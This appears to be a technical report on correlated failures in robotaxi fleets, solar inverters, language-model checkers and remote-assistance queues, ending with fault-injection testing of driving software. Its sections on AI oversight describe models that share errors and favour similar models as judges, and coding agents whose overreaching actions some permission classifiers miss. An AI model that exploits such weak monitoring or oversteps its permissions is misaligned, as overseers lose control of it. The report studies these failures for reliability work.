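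Waymo said that heavy congestion and unplanned road closures had disrupted its operations (The Next Web, *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4*, 2026). Some cars drove off once the traffic cleared, but others ran out of charge while idling, and crews towed them. Waymo employees and the fire department took several hours to get into the jam and clear the cars (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026).

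On a normal day, each car's battery charge is nearly independent of the others'. Cars start their shifts at different times and drive different distances, so they run low at different times and take turns at the depot. The jam kept many cars from their chargers for the same few hours. They used little energy for driving, but their computers, sensors and air conditioning kept drawing power. The cars with the least charge ran out first, and each became a fixed obstacle that made the cars behind it wait longer and use more charge.

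A reply from a remote assistant, the usual remedy, also cannot move a car with a flat battery. The car needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same jam.

Waymo and the city disagree about how much the cars contributed to the jam. Waymo points to the crowds and street closures. In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the cars were struggling with the growing traffic even before the fireworks, and that they later stopped in travel lanes and blocked key streets. Both accounts could be true, since the crowd may have caused the jam and the cars may then have brought it to a standstill. Sam Gebler, who heads the local firefighters' union, told KQED that the cars sometimes travel in a long line, and that if the leading car does not know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". He is describing a fourth way that cars can fail together, in which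 one car's failure causes the next car to fail, even though they shared no cause at first.

### Solar inverters that disconnected together

Power engineers had already seen how a sensible rule for one device can endanger a system with hundreds of thousands of them. An inverter converts the direct current from a solar panel to the alternating current of the grid. In continental Europe, the grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles per second. The frequency rises when power stations produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less.

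From the mid-2000s, German connection rules required small solar installations on the low-voltage network to disconnect immediately if the grid frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. The rule worked well when it applied to only a few rooftops. A frequency that high means generation exceeds demand, so removing some generation helps, and an inverter that has switched off cannot electrify a line that repair crews believe is dead.

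By the end of 2011, Germany had about 25,000 megawatts (MW) of solar capacity, most of it on the low-voltage network. Grid operators in continental Europe hold about 3,000 MW of fast reserve, enough to replace two very large power stations that fail together. On a sunny day, a rise to 50.2 Hz could have disconnected far more than 3,000 MW of solar generation within a fraction of a second. The surplus would have become a severe shortage, and the frequency would have fallen sharply.

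Grid frequency can reach the threshold. On 4 November 2006, the European grid split into three parts, and the frequency in the north-eastern part rose to about 51.4 Hz, according to the final report of UCTE, then the association of the continent's grid operators. Germany had little solar power at the time, and the split happened at night.

Germany first changed the rule for new installations. Under the connection rule VDE-AR-N 4105, which became binding in 2012, inverters reduce their output gradually above 50.2 Hz and disconnect only above 51.5 Hz. The reduction is 40% of the output at 50.2 Hz for each additional hertz, so at 50.7 Hz an inverter has cut its output by a fifth. In July 2012 the government issued an ordinance on system stability, the *Systemstabilitätsverordnung*, which required network operators to have around 315,000 older installations above 10 kilowatts refitted, with deadlines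 that ran to the end of 2014.

The danger was that all the inverters at risk had the same threshold. None had a defect, and each would have measured the frequency correctly and followed the rule exactly.

In California, inverters also misread their measurements. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut Fire burned under a major transmission corridor in the Cajon Pass, and its smoke and heat short-circuited the lines. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, counted 15 short circuits in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). Four of them led solar plants to cut their output. In the worst case, shortly before noon, the grid lost almost 1,200 MW. The plants' own inverters had stopped supplying power, even though the fire had not disconnected any of the plants.

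NERC traced about 700 MW of the loss to inverters that miscalculated the grid's frequency. The American grid runs at 60 Hz, so one cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds. A short circuit can abruptly shift the timing of the voltage wave, and an inverter that calculates frequency from a very short stretch of the wave may measure that shift as a sudden drop in frequency. Many inverters were set to disconnect if the frequency stayed at or below 57 Hz for 10 milliseconds, less than one cycle. They disconnected because they measured a frequency that low, although the true frequency never fell below about 59.86 Hz.

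The inverters detected a real disturbance but interpreted it wrongly. Another 450 MW or so was lost because the inverters were set to pause their output whenever the voltage dropped below 90% of normal.

NERC issued an industry alert in June 2017, and the main manufacturer involved changed its settings so that the inverters would wait out a distorted wave. That October another fire, Canyon 2, caused more short circuits, and the grid lost solar power again, about 900 MW. NERC's report on that event found no repeat of the frequency error, but other common causes remained. Inverters paused at low voltage, as some had before, or disconnected because of brief voltage spikes. NERC has since written a standard, PRC-029, that requires inverter-based plants to stay connected through disturbances of defined size, and federal regulators approved it in 2025.

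### Language models that make the same mistakes

Failures in software agents can also share a cause. Most of these agents rely on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce answers and plans. Developers often have one model check another's work, for the same reason that designers install two control circuits: if the two models err independently, the checker will catch most of the mistakes.

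Kim, Garg and colleagues tested that reasoning in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared the answers of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a task in which models rated how well job applicants' résumés fitted a vacancy. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time. On four-option questions, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

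Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying the checker from another supplier, the standard way to reduce β, therefore helps less with the models that developers most want to use.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that a checker misses an error. Suppose model A answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and model B raises an alarm whenever its own answer differs. If B is wrong on 10% of questions, independently of A, it will be wrong on 10 of A's 100 errors. If it gives the same wrong answer as A on a third of those, about three errors pass unnoticed. But if the same questions tend to be hard for both models, B might be wrong on 40 of A's 100 errors and give the same wrong answer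 on 60% of those. Then 24 errors would pass unnoticed, even though B could still be wrong on only 10% of questions overall.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

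Both papers rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, and developers have since replaced most of the models they cover. An agent that works for hours on a program has many more ways to be wrong, so two agents may be less likely to make the same mistake. But they may also misread the instructions in the same way, which would affect everything that follows. Until someone measures how often a particular pair of models fails together, a developer has no good reason to estimate it by multiplying their error rates. Other kinds of checks, such as running the program or verifying a proof by machine, do not depend on what either model learned in training.

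### When stopping is no longer safe

An autonomous car usually stops when it meets a problem it cannot solve, and this is usually a good response if only one car does it. A stationary car does little damage if it is hit at low speed, other drivers can go round it, and help can reach it, but each of these advantages depends on how many other cars have stopped.

On a street with two lanes in one direction, one stopped car leaves a lane open, but a second car beside it closes the street. Suppose that cars stop at random among 2,000 stretches of road. With ten stopped cars, the chance that any two share a stretch is about 2%. With a hundred, there will be two or three such pairs on average. Ten times as many cars produce about a hundred times as many pairs, because each stopped car can pair with any other. Real robotaxis gather on busy streets, so they would share a stretch more often than this.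 Researchers have studied this effect by simulating blocked roads.

Drivers who find a street blocked turn into the next one, which then fills up. This traffic also blocks the detours that fire engines and tow trucks would use. A stopped car that would have blocked a street for ten minutes on its own can block it for an hour if the tow truck is stuck behind other stopped cars.

The usual definition of a minimal risk condition does not capture this, because it applies to one car at a time. A hundred cars could each meet it and together close a district. Likewise, if the German grid had collapsed, each inverter would have been in its own safe state.

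An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily defended the stop in Wuhan as a deliberate safety strategy, in which a car that meets something unexpected runs a self-check and stops. TechNode cites analysts who reply that such a mechanism may not have allowed for the effect of a large-scale failure on public traffic. Zhu argues that the cars should have pulled over to the roadside instead of stopping in active lanes. Stopping in an active lane on an elevated ring road is dangerous even for one car, because other drivers approach at speed and passengers cannot safely get out.

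China's regulators have moved towards Zhu's position. Drafters completed a mandatory safety standard for automated driving in June 2026 and submitted it for approval. According to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, a commentary on the Wuhan outage, the draft allows remote assistance but forbids a car to depend on it for the driving task. If communications fail, the car must reach a safe state on its own, for example by slowing down and pulling over. The requirement would prevent a repeat of Wuhan only if "safe" excludes stopping in a live traffic lane, as the Apollo Go cars apparently did.

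The German solution suggests another possibility, which is to vary how and when units respond. Cars that lose contact could finish the current trip, drive to the nearest side street or head for different parking places, depending on where they are. Each option keeps a car moving for a while without remote guidance, and whether that is acceptable depends on what has failed. A car that has lost only its radio link still has its cameras and brakes, and can generally reach the kerb. A car whose driving software may be faulty should stop where it is, and if the defect arrived in an update, every other car that installed it should stop too.

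## How human assistance runs out

A robotaxi that has stopped because it cannot determine how to proceed often needs an answer from a remote assistant before it can move. The wait depends partly on how quickly the assistant works, but much more on how many other cars need help at the same time. Telephone engineers worked out the mathematics of such waits a century ago for callers waiting for a free operator, and it applies to robotaxis with a few changes.

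### Requests, assistants and waiting time

Requests reach the operations centre at an average rate of λ a minute. Each of the c assistants on duty completes μ requests a minute, so one request takes 1/μ minutes on average. The load, a = λ/μ, is the average number of assistants busy with requests. The utilisation, ρ = a/c, is the fraction of their time that assistants spend on requests. If ρ reaches 1, requests arrive at least as fast as the assistants can answer them, and the queue keeps growing.

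Some requests have to wait even when ρ is well below 1, because they arrive irregularly. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published a formula in 1917 for the probability that a caller finds every operator busy. Engineers now call it Erlang C:

P(wait) = A / (A + sum over k from 0 to c − 1 of a^k / k!), where A = (a^c / c!) / (1 − ρ)

The mean wait before an assistant picks up a request, counting those that get an immediate answer as zero, is

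W = P(wait) / (cμ − λ)

Both formulas assume that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the time needed to answer each one varies randomly, that assistants take them in order, and that no request is abandoned.

An invented fleet of 800 cars has 35 assistants, each of whom can complete one request a minute. A moving car sends a request every 30 minutes on average, so its request rate r is 1/30 a minute and the fleet sends about 26.7 requests a minute. About one request in twelve has to wait, and the mean wait is 0.6 seconds. The table shows what happens if the same 35 assistants receive more requests.

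| Requests a minute | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.7 | 76% | 8% | 0.6 seconds |
| 31.5 | 90% | 44% | 7.5 seconds |
| 34 | 97% | 81% | 49 seconds |
| 34.5 | 99% | 90% | 1 minute 48 seconds |

Between the first row and the third, requests rise by just over a quarter, but the mean wait grows about eighty-fold because the centre's spare capacity, cμ − λ, shrinks. If ten extra requests arrive by chance, assistants with spare capacity for 8.3 requests a minute clear the backlog in a little over a minute. With spare capacity for only one request a minute, they need ten minutes, and another burst will probably arrive before they finish.

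### A surge in a finite fleet

Suppose a power cut triples the request rate to one every 10 minutes per moving car. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 80 requests a minute to assistants who can answer 35. Erlang C has no solution here because it assumes an unlimited supply of callers, so the queue would grow forever. In a real fleet the queue is limited, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests.

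Each car alternates between driving for 1/r minutes on average and standing still for R minutes, the response time, which includes both the wait and the answer. When every assistant is busy, the centre completes cμ requests a minute. The number of cars must equal the rate at which they complete this cycle multiplied by the length of the cycle, so N = cμ × (1/r + R), or

R = N/(cμ) − 1/r

For the hypothetical surge, R = 800/35 − 10, or about 12.9 minutes. At any moment about 450 cars are stopped and 350 are moving, and the moving cars send the 35 requests a minute that the assistants can handle.

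With 70 assistants instead of 35, the response time falls to about 1.4 minutes. Halving the request rate during the surge, so that each moving car requests help every 20 minutes, reduces it to about 2.9 minutes without extra staff. Withdrawing half the fleet works as well as doubling the staff, because the formula depends on the number of cars per assistant.

None of these inputs comes from Waymo, which has not published its own. The results are also lower bounds on the true averages, because they assume no assistant is ever idle. They are close to the true averages when the queue is long, but with 70 assistants the queue sometimes empties, and the true average is nearer 1.5 minutes.

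The shortage also develops quickly. In the hypothetical surge, about 290 cars are stopped after ten minutes and about 430 after half an hour. Off-duty staff who need half an hour to log on would therefore arrive after most of the backlog has formed. Once the request rate returns to normal, the original 35 assistants need nearly another half hour to clear it.

### Stopped cars that create more requests

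Stopped cars can themselves raise the request rate, which the calculation so far has treated as fixed by outside events. They narrow the street and other drivers squeeze past them, so cars that would otherwise have handled the junction now face a situation they cannot interpret.

Waymo's account of the San Francisco blackout includes both parts of this loop. Waymo told the CPUC that cars waiting for confirmation contributed to congestion, and it named congestion as a possible cause of the stops. It did not estimate how strongly one affected the other.

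Even a moderate effect can sustain a jam. Suppose that under normal conditions in the invented fleet, each moving car's request rate rises by 1/30 a minute for every 200 stopped cars. On an ordinary day about 30 cars are stopped at any moment and the assistants keep up. If a brief disturbance stops 90 cars, the assistants gradually clear them. If it stops 110, the remaining cars send more than 35 requests a minute, so the number of stopped cars keeps rising until it settles at about 500. It stays there after the disturbance ends because the stopped cars cause enough new requests to keep it there.

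In this example, 42 assistants, only seven more than the centre has, would be enough to keep the fleet from getting stuck in that state. But a manager couldn't tell from an ordinary day's statistics that the extra seven were needed, because the average wait is already short.

### Emergency crews on hold

Firefighters and dispatchers who need a car moved form a second queue, which grew along with the first during the blackout. There were few callers, but they spent most of their time on hold. City dispatchers' calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes over roughly five hours. Even if they had spent all of that time talking, they would have kept one person busy for only about half the period.

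Other people also use the hotline, and the calls bunched together in the evening, so one person might not have been enough. But in the invented surge, reserving one of the 35 assistants for these calls would lengthen the cars' average response time by only about 40 seconds.

Waymo has not explained exactly how the surge in cars' requests slowed the hotline. The same people may have handled both. Waymo's Event Response Team, a senior group within remote assistance, coordinates with emergency responders, handles collisions and arranges towing. A blackout increases all of these tasks at once. SFCTA (2026) reports that Waymo has since given hotline staff more training and introduced a form of triage.

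A California law, AB 1777, required companies to provide, by 1 July 2026, a line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A federal bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would require a round-the-clock hotline for public officials and response plans for emergency crews (KQED, 2026). But Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, told city supervisors that remote staff sometimes cannot move a car even when firefighters reach them.

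Someone then has to go to the car, as happened more than 60 times during the blackout, which creates a third queue, for roadside crews and tow trucks. A tow truck has to drive from one job to the next, whereas a remote assistant can answer a car in Phoenix and then one in San Francisco. Waymo's preparations for the fireworks on 4 July 2026 included sending an employee to the city's emergency operations centre and having a team ready to drive stuck cars by hand. Clearing the stalled cars still took two hours, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

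Passengers also rely on remote staff to answer their calls. In May 2026 a Waymo drove through a closed lane in a motorway construction zone, past workers and police officers shouting at it to stop. One of the passengers, Elliot Slade, told The New York Times (republished in The Star) that he pressed the support button and nobody answered until the car had left the motorway.

### What operators disclose about staffing

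In letters sent on 3 February, Senator Markey asked the companies for most of the numbers that the queueing formulas need: how often cars request help, how long they wait for a human to begin responding, and how many vehicles there are per assistant (Markey, 2026). The companies answered in February and March, mostly without giving the numbers.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that the frequency of help requests "varies" and that if nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility said only that it employs a "relatively small number" of assistants, all in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Tesla described operators in Austin and Palo Alto who watch a queue of help requests, but did not say how long the queue gets. As a last resort, the operators can drive a stationary car out of a bad position at up to 10 miles an hour.

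Waymo's letter is the most detailed on staffing. The roughly 70 assistants on duty work from four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. If one centre fails, the others take over its work. The average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". Waymo plans staffing from records of requests by city and time of day, but withheld those records.

Several companies also gave figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant. Waymo's median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. One of the five findings from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey covered these figures and criticised the differences between companies. Latency may matter if an assistant acts on an outdated picture, but it adds almost nothing to a car's wait in a surge. The 12.9-minute response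 in the invented case is about three thousand times as long as Waymo's 250-millisecond latency.

Waymo's figure of "a matter of seconds" is an average over ordinary and extraordinary days, so waits can still be very long during a rare surge. Waymo also wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an assistant answers, which makes a slow reply harmless on most days. But at a dark signal in December, a car that had asked for confirmation waited until an assistant dealt with the request. Statistics from requests that a car can drop therefore do not predict what happens with requests that it cannot drop.

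### Why cars per assistant is a poor measure

In the invented fleet, the mean wait is 0.6 seconds on the ordinary day, but a response takes 12.9 minutes in the surge. There are 23 cars per assistant in both cases, and only the request rate differs.

The ratio also misleads when it compares fleets of different sizes. A fleet of 80 cars with four assistants has only 20 cars per assistant, but at the same request rate of one per car every 30 minutes, its mean wait is about 17 seconds because four people can easily all be busy at once. Large teams absorb chance variation better, so a growing company can give each assistant more cars and still shorten its average wait. That saving depends on requests being independent, and it uses up capacity that would have helped in a surge.

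For the same reason, Waymo's ratio of about 43 vehicles per assistant in February 2026 does not show that the company is understaffed. By August its fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 cars, The Star reported. If the number of assistants had stayed at 70, the ratio would have risen to 57, but each assistant's workload could still have fallen if cars requested help less often.

A plan for surges would be more informative. Keeping 70 people on duty at all hours takes around 300 employees working 40 hours a week, so Waymo may have more than 200 trained people off duty at any moment. It is unknown how many of them could be answering requests within ten minutes. At the March hearing, Waymo's product director Chinmay Jain said the company could increase the number of assistants to match demand, but his colleague Sam Cooper could not say how many staff it had added for surges. Missy Cummings, director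 of the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, argues that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, Insurance Journal reported. She and Philip Koopman favour extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

Of the seven letters, only Zoox's describes reducing demand as well as adding staff. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are across its centres in real time. If necessary, it brings in more assistants, transfers sessions to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis would help in a surge like the invented one, but Zoox gave no threshold for doing so. Cars already on the road can also keep adding requests until they have somewhere to go.

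### How much one person can supervise

Human-robot interaction researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage "fan-out". In the simplest calculation, if each robot works alone for 30 minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is 31, because the person can serve 30 others before the first needs help again. This is the queueing model at 100% utilisation, with no allowance for bunching or human limits.

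Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested those limits in *Developing operator capacity estimates for supervisory control of autonomous vehicles*. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated in-flight missiles to new targets. Performance and situational awareness fell significantly with 16 missiles. The results suggested that people perform worse once they are busy more than about 70% of the time. Staff in the invented operations centre are busier than that on an ordinary day.

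In *Predicting controller capacity in supervisory control of multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting times to the fan-out calculation for drones, including time spent in queues and the time an operator needs to work out what a particular drone is doing. The predicted number of drones per person dropped by up to 67%. Even when the drones were highly automated and needed intervention only in exceptional cases, it dropped by 36%, because operators were slow to notice that a drone needed attention.

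Remote assistants answer one car at a time and do not have to track a group, so they should be able to serve more vehicles than a missile operator. But they see each street for the first time when a request arrives. The 70% limit from missile control is therefore a reason to be cautious about running assistants close to full load, but it is not a staffing rule for robotaxis.

One person can supervise many more robots when a single command can direct a whole group. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied military field exercises in *Can a single human supervise a swarm of 100 heterogeneous robots?* and concluded that one person could, although the commander's estimated workload sometimes exceeded the overload threshold. The robots had shared tasks and plans, so the commander did not have to handle a hundred separate requests. Robotaxi operators could similarly give one instruction to every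 car in a blacked-out district.

Control rooms in chemical plants and refineries sound an alarm when a temperature, pressure or level goes outside its limits, and one disturbance can trigger hundreds of alarms, too many for one operator to handle. The industry standard ISA-18.2 describes an alarm flood as a rate too high for an operator to manage effectively, and gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion. Split evenly, that is about one alarm every five seconds for each operator, more than twelve times the rate in the ISA-18.2 example. The designers had also classed 87% of the plant's alarms as high priority, which gave the operators little help in deciding which to deal with first.

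Unlike those operators, remote assistants never face the whole list of requests, because software assigns them one at a time. This helps them concentrate but can hide the requests' common cause. An assistant who approves thirty crossings at thirty dark signals may not know that every colleague is doing the same. Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which gives that information to someone who can act on it.

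Answering faster would also help, since halving the time per request has the same effect in the formula as doubling the staff, but it risks more mistakes. Markey's office reported that federal investigators found a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Waymo removes assistants from duty for retraining when they make mistakes. That is sensible on an ordinary day, but if pressure led to more errors during a surge, the rule would shrink the team when it was busiest.

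### Approving the actions of software agents

Software agents that write and run programs also stop to ask people for permission, for example before deleting a file or installing a package. The published data are better for these agents than for robotaxis, but they come mainly from one company, Anthropic, about its programming agent Claude Code.

*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. People may be approving without reading, or nearly all the requests may be harmless, and we can't tell which from the approval rate alone. The same uncertainty applies to Waymo's confirmation checks.

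Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to watch and step in instead of approving each step. Watching avoids a queue of requests, but it works only if the person notices the problem, and Cummings and Mitchell found that much of the delay was in noticing.

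One person running several agents can become a bottleneck, just as an operations centre can. Suppose a programmer runs 10 agents, each agent works for 10 minutes before it needs an answer, and each answer takes 2 minutes of thought. The finite-fleet formula gives a mean response time of 10 × 2 − 10 = 10 minutes, so each agent spends half its time waiting. The programmer can clear the queue by thinking less about each answer, and only their own judgement stops them from doing so.

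Anthropic has tried to reduce the number of requests instead. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that running the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the harm it can do, cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. For its auto mode, Anthropic gave an existing Claude model written criteria for deciding which actions to block. The system missed 17% of the overreaching actions in a small set of real cases. That is worse than a careful person would hope to do, but possibly better than someone who approves everything.

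### Whether better autonomy solves the problem

Operators respond to concerns about staffing by saying that better cars will need less help. Waymo wrote to Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially and that it expected further improvement. A Waymo spokesperson, Sandy Karp, told The New York Times that the rate of "edge cases", the industry's term for unusual situations, was also decreasing as the company expanded. In the hypothetical surge, halving the request rate cut the response time by more than three quarters, which partly supports the operators' argument.

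Motional, another robotaxi developer, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Assistants therefore deal mostly with other kinds of problem now, but the percentages don't show whether they handle fewer requests overall. If the number of other requests stayed the same, the total fell by almost nine tenths. If the total stayed the same, the other requests have grown more than ninefold.

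If engineers first eliminate the common, isolated requests for help, the average number of requests falls faster than the peak. An odd obstacle, such as a fallen ladder, usually stops one car at a time, and engineers can collect thousands of examples and teach the cars to go round it. A blackout or a crowd leaving a fireworks show causes many requests at once, but such events are rare and differ each time.

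Cutting staff as the cars improve could lengthen response times in a blackout. Waymo wrote that as requests per mile fall, "our staffing levels will change accordingly". Suppose that ordinary requests in the invented fleet fall tenfold, to one every 300 minutes per moving car. Six assistants could then handle them with a mean wait of about one second. If a power cut raised the rate to one request every 20 minutes, half the rate of the original surge, the response time would be 800/6 − 20, or about 113 minutes. That is almost nine times as long as in the original surge, even though the cars would need help less often both on ordinary days and in blackouts.

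This example is deliberately harsh. Waymo's assistants serve all its cities, so more of them can handle a surge in one city if the others are quiet. The company can also reduce clustered requests. Its system for marking a blacked-out region is meant to prevent the kind of requests that overwhelmed assistants in December 2025, and in a similar power cut it should help more than extra staff would. But the system addresses only power cuts, and would not have helped the cars that ran out of charge on 4 July.

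Matthew Raifman, who researches autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that such events are edge cases. He told The New York Times that tens of thousands of people gathering for a marathon or festival is a normal weekend in a big city. If he is right, operators will see clustered requests often enough to plan for them from experience.

Koopman raises a different problem, that cars often do not detect when they are in trouble and so do not request help. A falling request rate could therefore mean that cars interpret more situations correctly or that they misinterpret situations with more confidence. An operator could check which by having people review a random sample of trips with no help requests. To see whether the remaining requests cluster in time, it would need to compare the busiest five minutes of each month with the average. Waymo's records by city and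 time of day are probably detailed enough for that.

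## Fault injection in a single system

A fleet's records of help requests cover only problems its cars have already encountered. With fault injection, engineers can choose a problem and see how a single car or software agent responds.

### One experiment from start to finish

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) reports thousands of experiments run in a simulator with a tool called DriveFI. One tested what happens when a self-driving program suddenly demands full throttle for no reason.

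The target was the throttle command that the program sends to the car. The fault model, the rule for how the target goes wrong, set the command to its maximum. The trigger time was frame 400 of a simulated city drive, and the duration was 30 frames, about four seconds at 7.5 frames a second.

The team also ran the same drive 50 times without a fault. Engineers call these golden runs and need many of them because a simulated drive varies a little each time. In these runs, the median of the car's closest distance to anything in its path was about 11 metres. With the fault, the car came within a metre of an obstacle because it had too little time to stop.

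A different driving program recovered from a 30-frame throttle fault. Its car sped up, braked more than in the fault-free runs until it had lost the extra speed, and then drove on normally. Jha and colleagues concluded that recovery depends on where and when the fault occurs and how many frames it lasts.

### Where to inject the fault

Testers can inject a fault at any point between the sensors and the wheels. At the sensors, they can drop camera frames, blur images or delete readings from a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents an open-source toolkit for camera, radar and lidar faults, and notes that earlier tools typically handled one kind of sensor, or at most cameras and lidar together.

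The next place to inject a fault is the perception output, the list of objects the software has found around the car. A tester might delete a pedestrian from it. Testers can also inject faults later, in planning. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recorded a driving program's actions on a clear road and replayed them on a road with obstacles, so the car drove as if the road were clear.

Faults in computing hardware are usually bit flips, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Testers can also alter the messages between software modules. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes a tool for a self-driving racing car that intercepts messages, changes the chosen part and passes them on, while the other modules run unmodified. Finally, testers can alter the commands to the actuators, which work the throttle, brakes and steering.

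A fault near the sensors must get past more of the system's defences to affect the car. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests in which a real embedded computer drove a simulated car. Bit flips in the control software caused the most failed drives, followed by those in planning and then perception. When the computer instead lost 10% of its camera frames, the car completed 94% of drives behind another vehicle but only 55% of overtaking manoeuvres.

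Injecting near the actuators produces more failures, but it skips the question of whether any real fault would lead to that command.

### AVFI and the trouble with random faults

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018), a simpler tool from the same group as DriveFI, established the basic method for driving software. It tested a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights learned from examples. The network drove a car in CARLA, an open-source city driving simulator, using one forward-facing camera.

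AVFI can inject four classes of fault. Data faults alter sensor readings, and hardware faults flip bits or hold them at one value. Timing faults make data arrive late, out of order or not at all, and machine learning faults add noise to the neural network's weights. The tool measures the share of trips that the car completes within a time limit, traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time between a fault and the violation it causes. In preliminary tests, delays of up to about two seconds between the network's decisions and the car's actions significantly increased violations per kilometre.

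Randomly chosen faults are mostly harmless. DriveFI injected 2,400 random bit flips into the graphics processor running DriveAV, NVIDIA's driving program. About 1.9% of the flips changed a driving command and 7.35% made the program crash or hang, but none put the simulated car in danger. Fresh sensor data usually arrived before an error could spread, and the control software smoothed out sudden changes. At most moments in a drive, the car also has enough safety margin to tolerate a small error.

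Longer faults did more damage. Holding one output at a wrong value for 10 to 100 frames caused hazards in a few runs.

### How DriveFI predicts which faults are dangerous

DriveFI looks for the rare moments when a single-frame fault would be enough. It calculates a safety margin

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop at the hardest comfortable braking. The car is safe if δ is positive both forwards and sideways, with lane boundaries counted as obstacles. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it.

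For example, a car travelling at 20 metres a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the nearest obstacle is 41 metres away, the margin is one metre. A fault that raises the speed to 20.5 metres a second lengthens the stopping distance to about 42 metres, one metre more than the distance to the obstacle.

DriveFI uses a Bayesian network to predict how each fault will affect δ, which avoids simulating every fault. The network is a set of variables joined by arrows, and each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software, from the objects it perceives to its commands and the car's motion, over three successive frames. The team estimated the probabilities from golden runs and from runs with random faults.

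The search has four steps:

1. Run each drive without faults and record the variables at every frame.
2. For each frame and each possible fault, set the corrupted variable to its faulty value in the network. Variables that the fault cannot affect keep their recorded values.
3. Use the network to predict the car's speed and direction at the next frame, then calculate the stopping distance and δ from equations of motion.
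4. If the fault would remove the margin, put it on a list, and simulate only the faults on that list.

In step 2, DriveFI also removes the arrows that lead into the corrupted variable. A high throttle value is normally evidence that the road ahead is clear, because the software accelerates on clear roads. If the arrows stayed, the network would also infer a clear road from an injected throttle value and underestimate the danger.

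### What DriveFI found

The team used this search on Apollo 3.0, Baidu's open-source driving program, in three simulated city drives of 2,400 frames each. With 41 types of fault, such as maximum throttle or a vanished obstacle, each drive had 98,400 possible faults. At nine minutes per simulation, testing them all for one drive would take 615 days. DriveFI found 561 safety-critical faults across the three drives in less than four hours, while 5,000 random injections across Apollo and DriveAV over several weeks had found none.

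The team tested the 561 predictions by simulating the faults, which took another 54 hours. Of these faults, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, meaning that the car came within a metre of something in its path or moved more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. About 95% of the hazards were collisions with a pedestrian. All 460 faults fell in 68 of the 7,200 frames, typically when the software first registered a pedestrian or began to brake. One drive, with no other vehicle in the car's path, had no critical faults.

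Even with the simulations included, the search was more than 250 times faster than trying every fault in a single drive. The contrast with random injection is less clear. The 460 confirmed faults make up about 0.16% of the full list for the three drives, so 5,000 random picks from that list should have included about eight. The random tests probably found none because many of them injected other kinds of fault, such as bit flips in DriveAV's graphics processor. The number of dangerous faults the network missed is also unknown, because the team could not simulate every fault the network rejected.

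### Injecting false perceptions

DriveFI needs access to a program's internal variables, which an outside tester may not have. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026, first released in 2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues inject faults only where perception results pass to the control software. They define a hallucination as a false perception that the control software accepts as real, whatever sensor or program caused it.

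The simulated car has to cross a one-way street at a junction without signals, through a stream of five cars that have the right of way. It starts 250 metres away and adjusts its speed to reach a gap in the traffic. The open-source simulator OpenDS runs the traffic, and a simple control program in MATLAB, a mathematical software package, drives the car.

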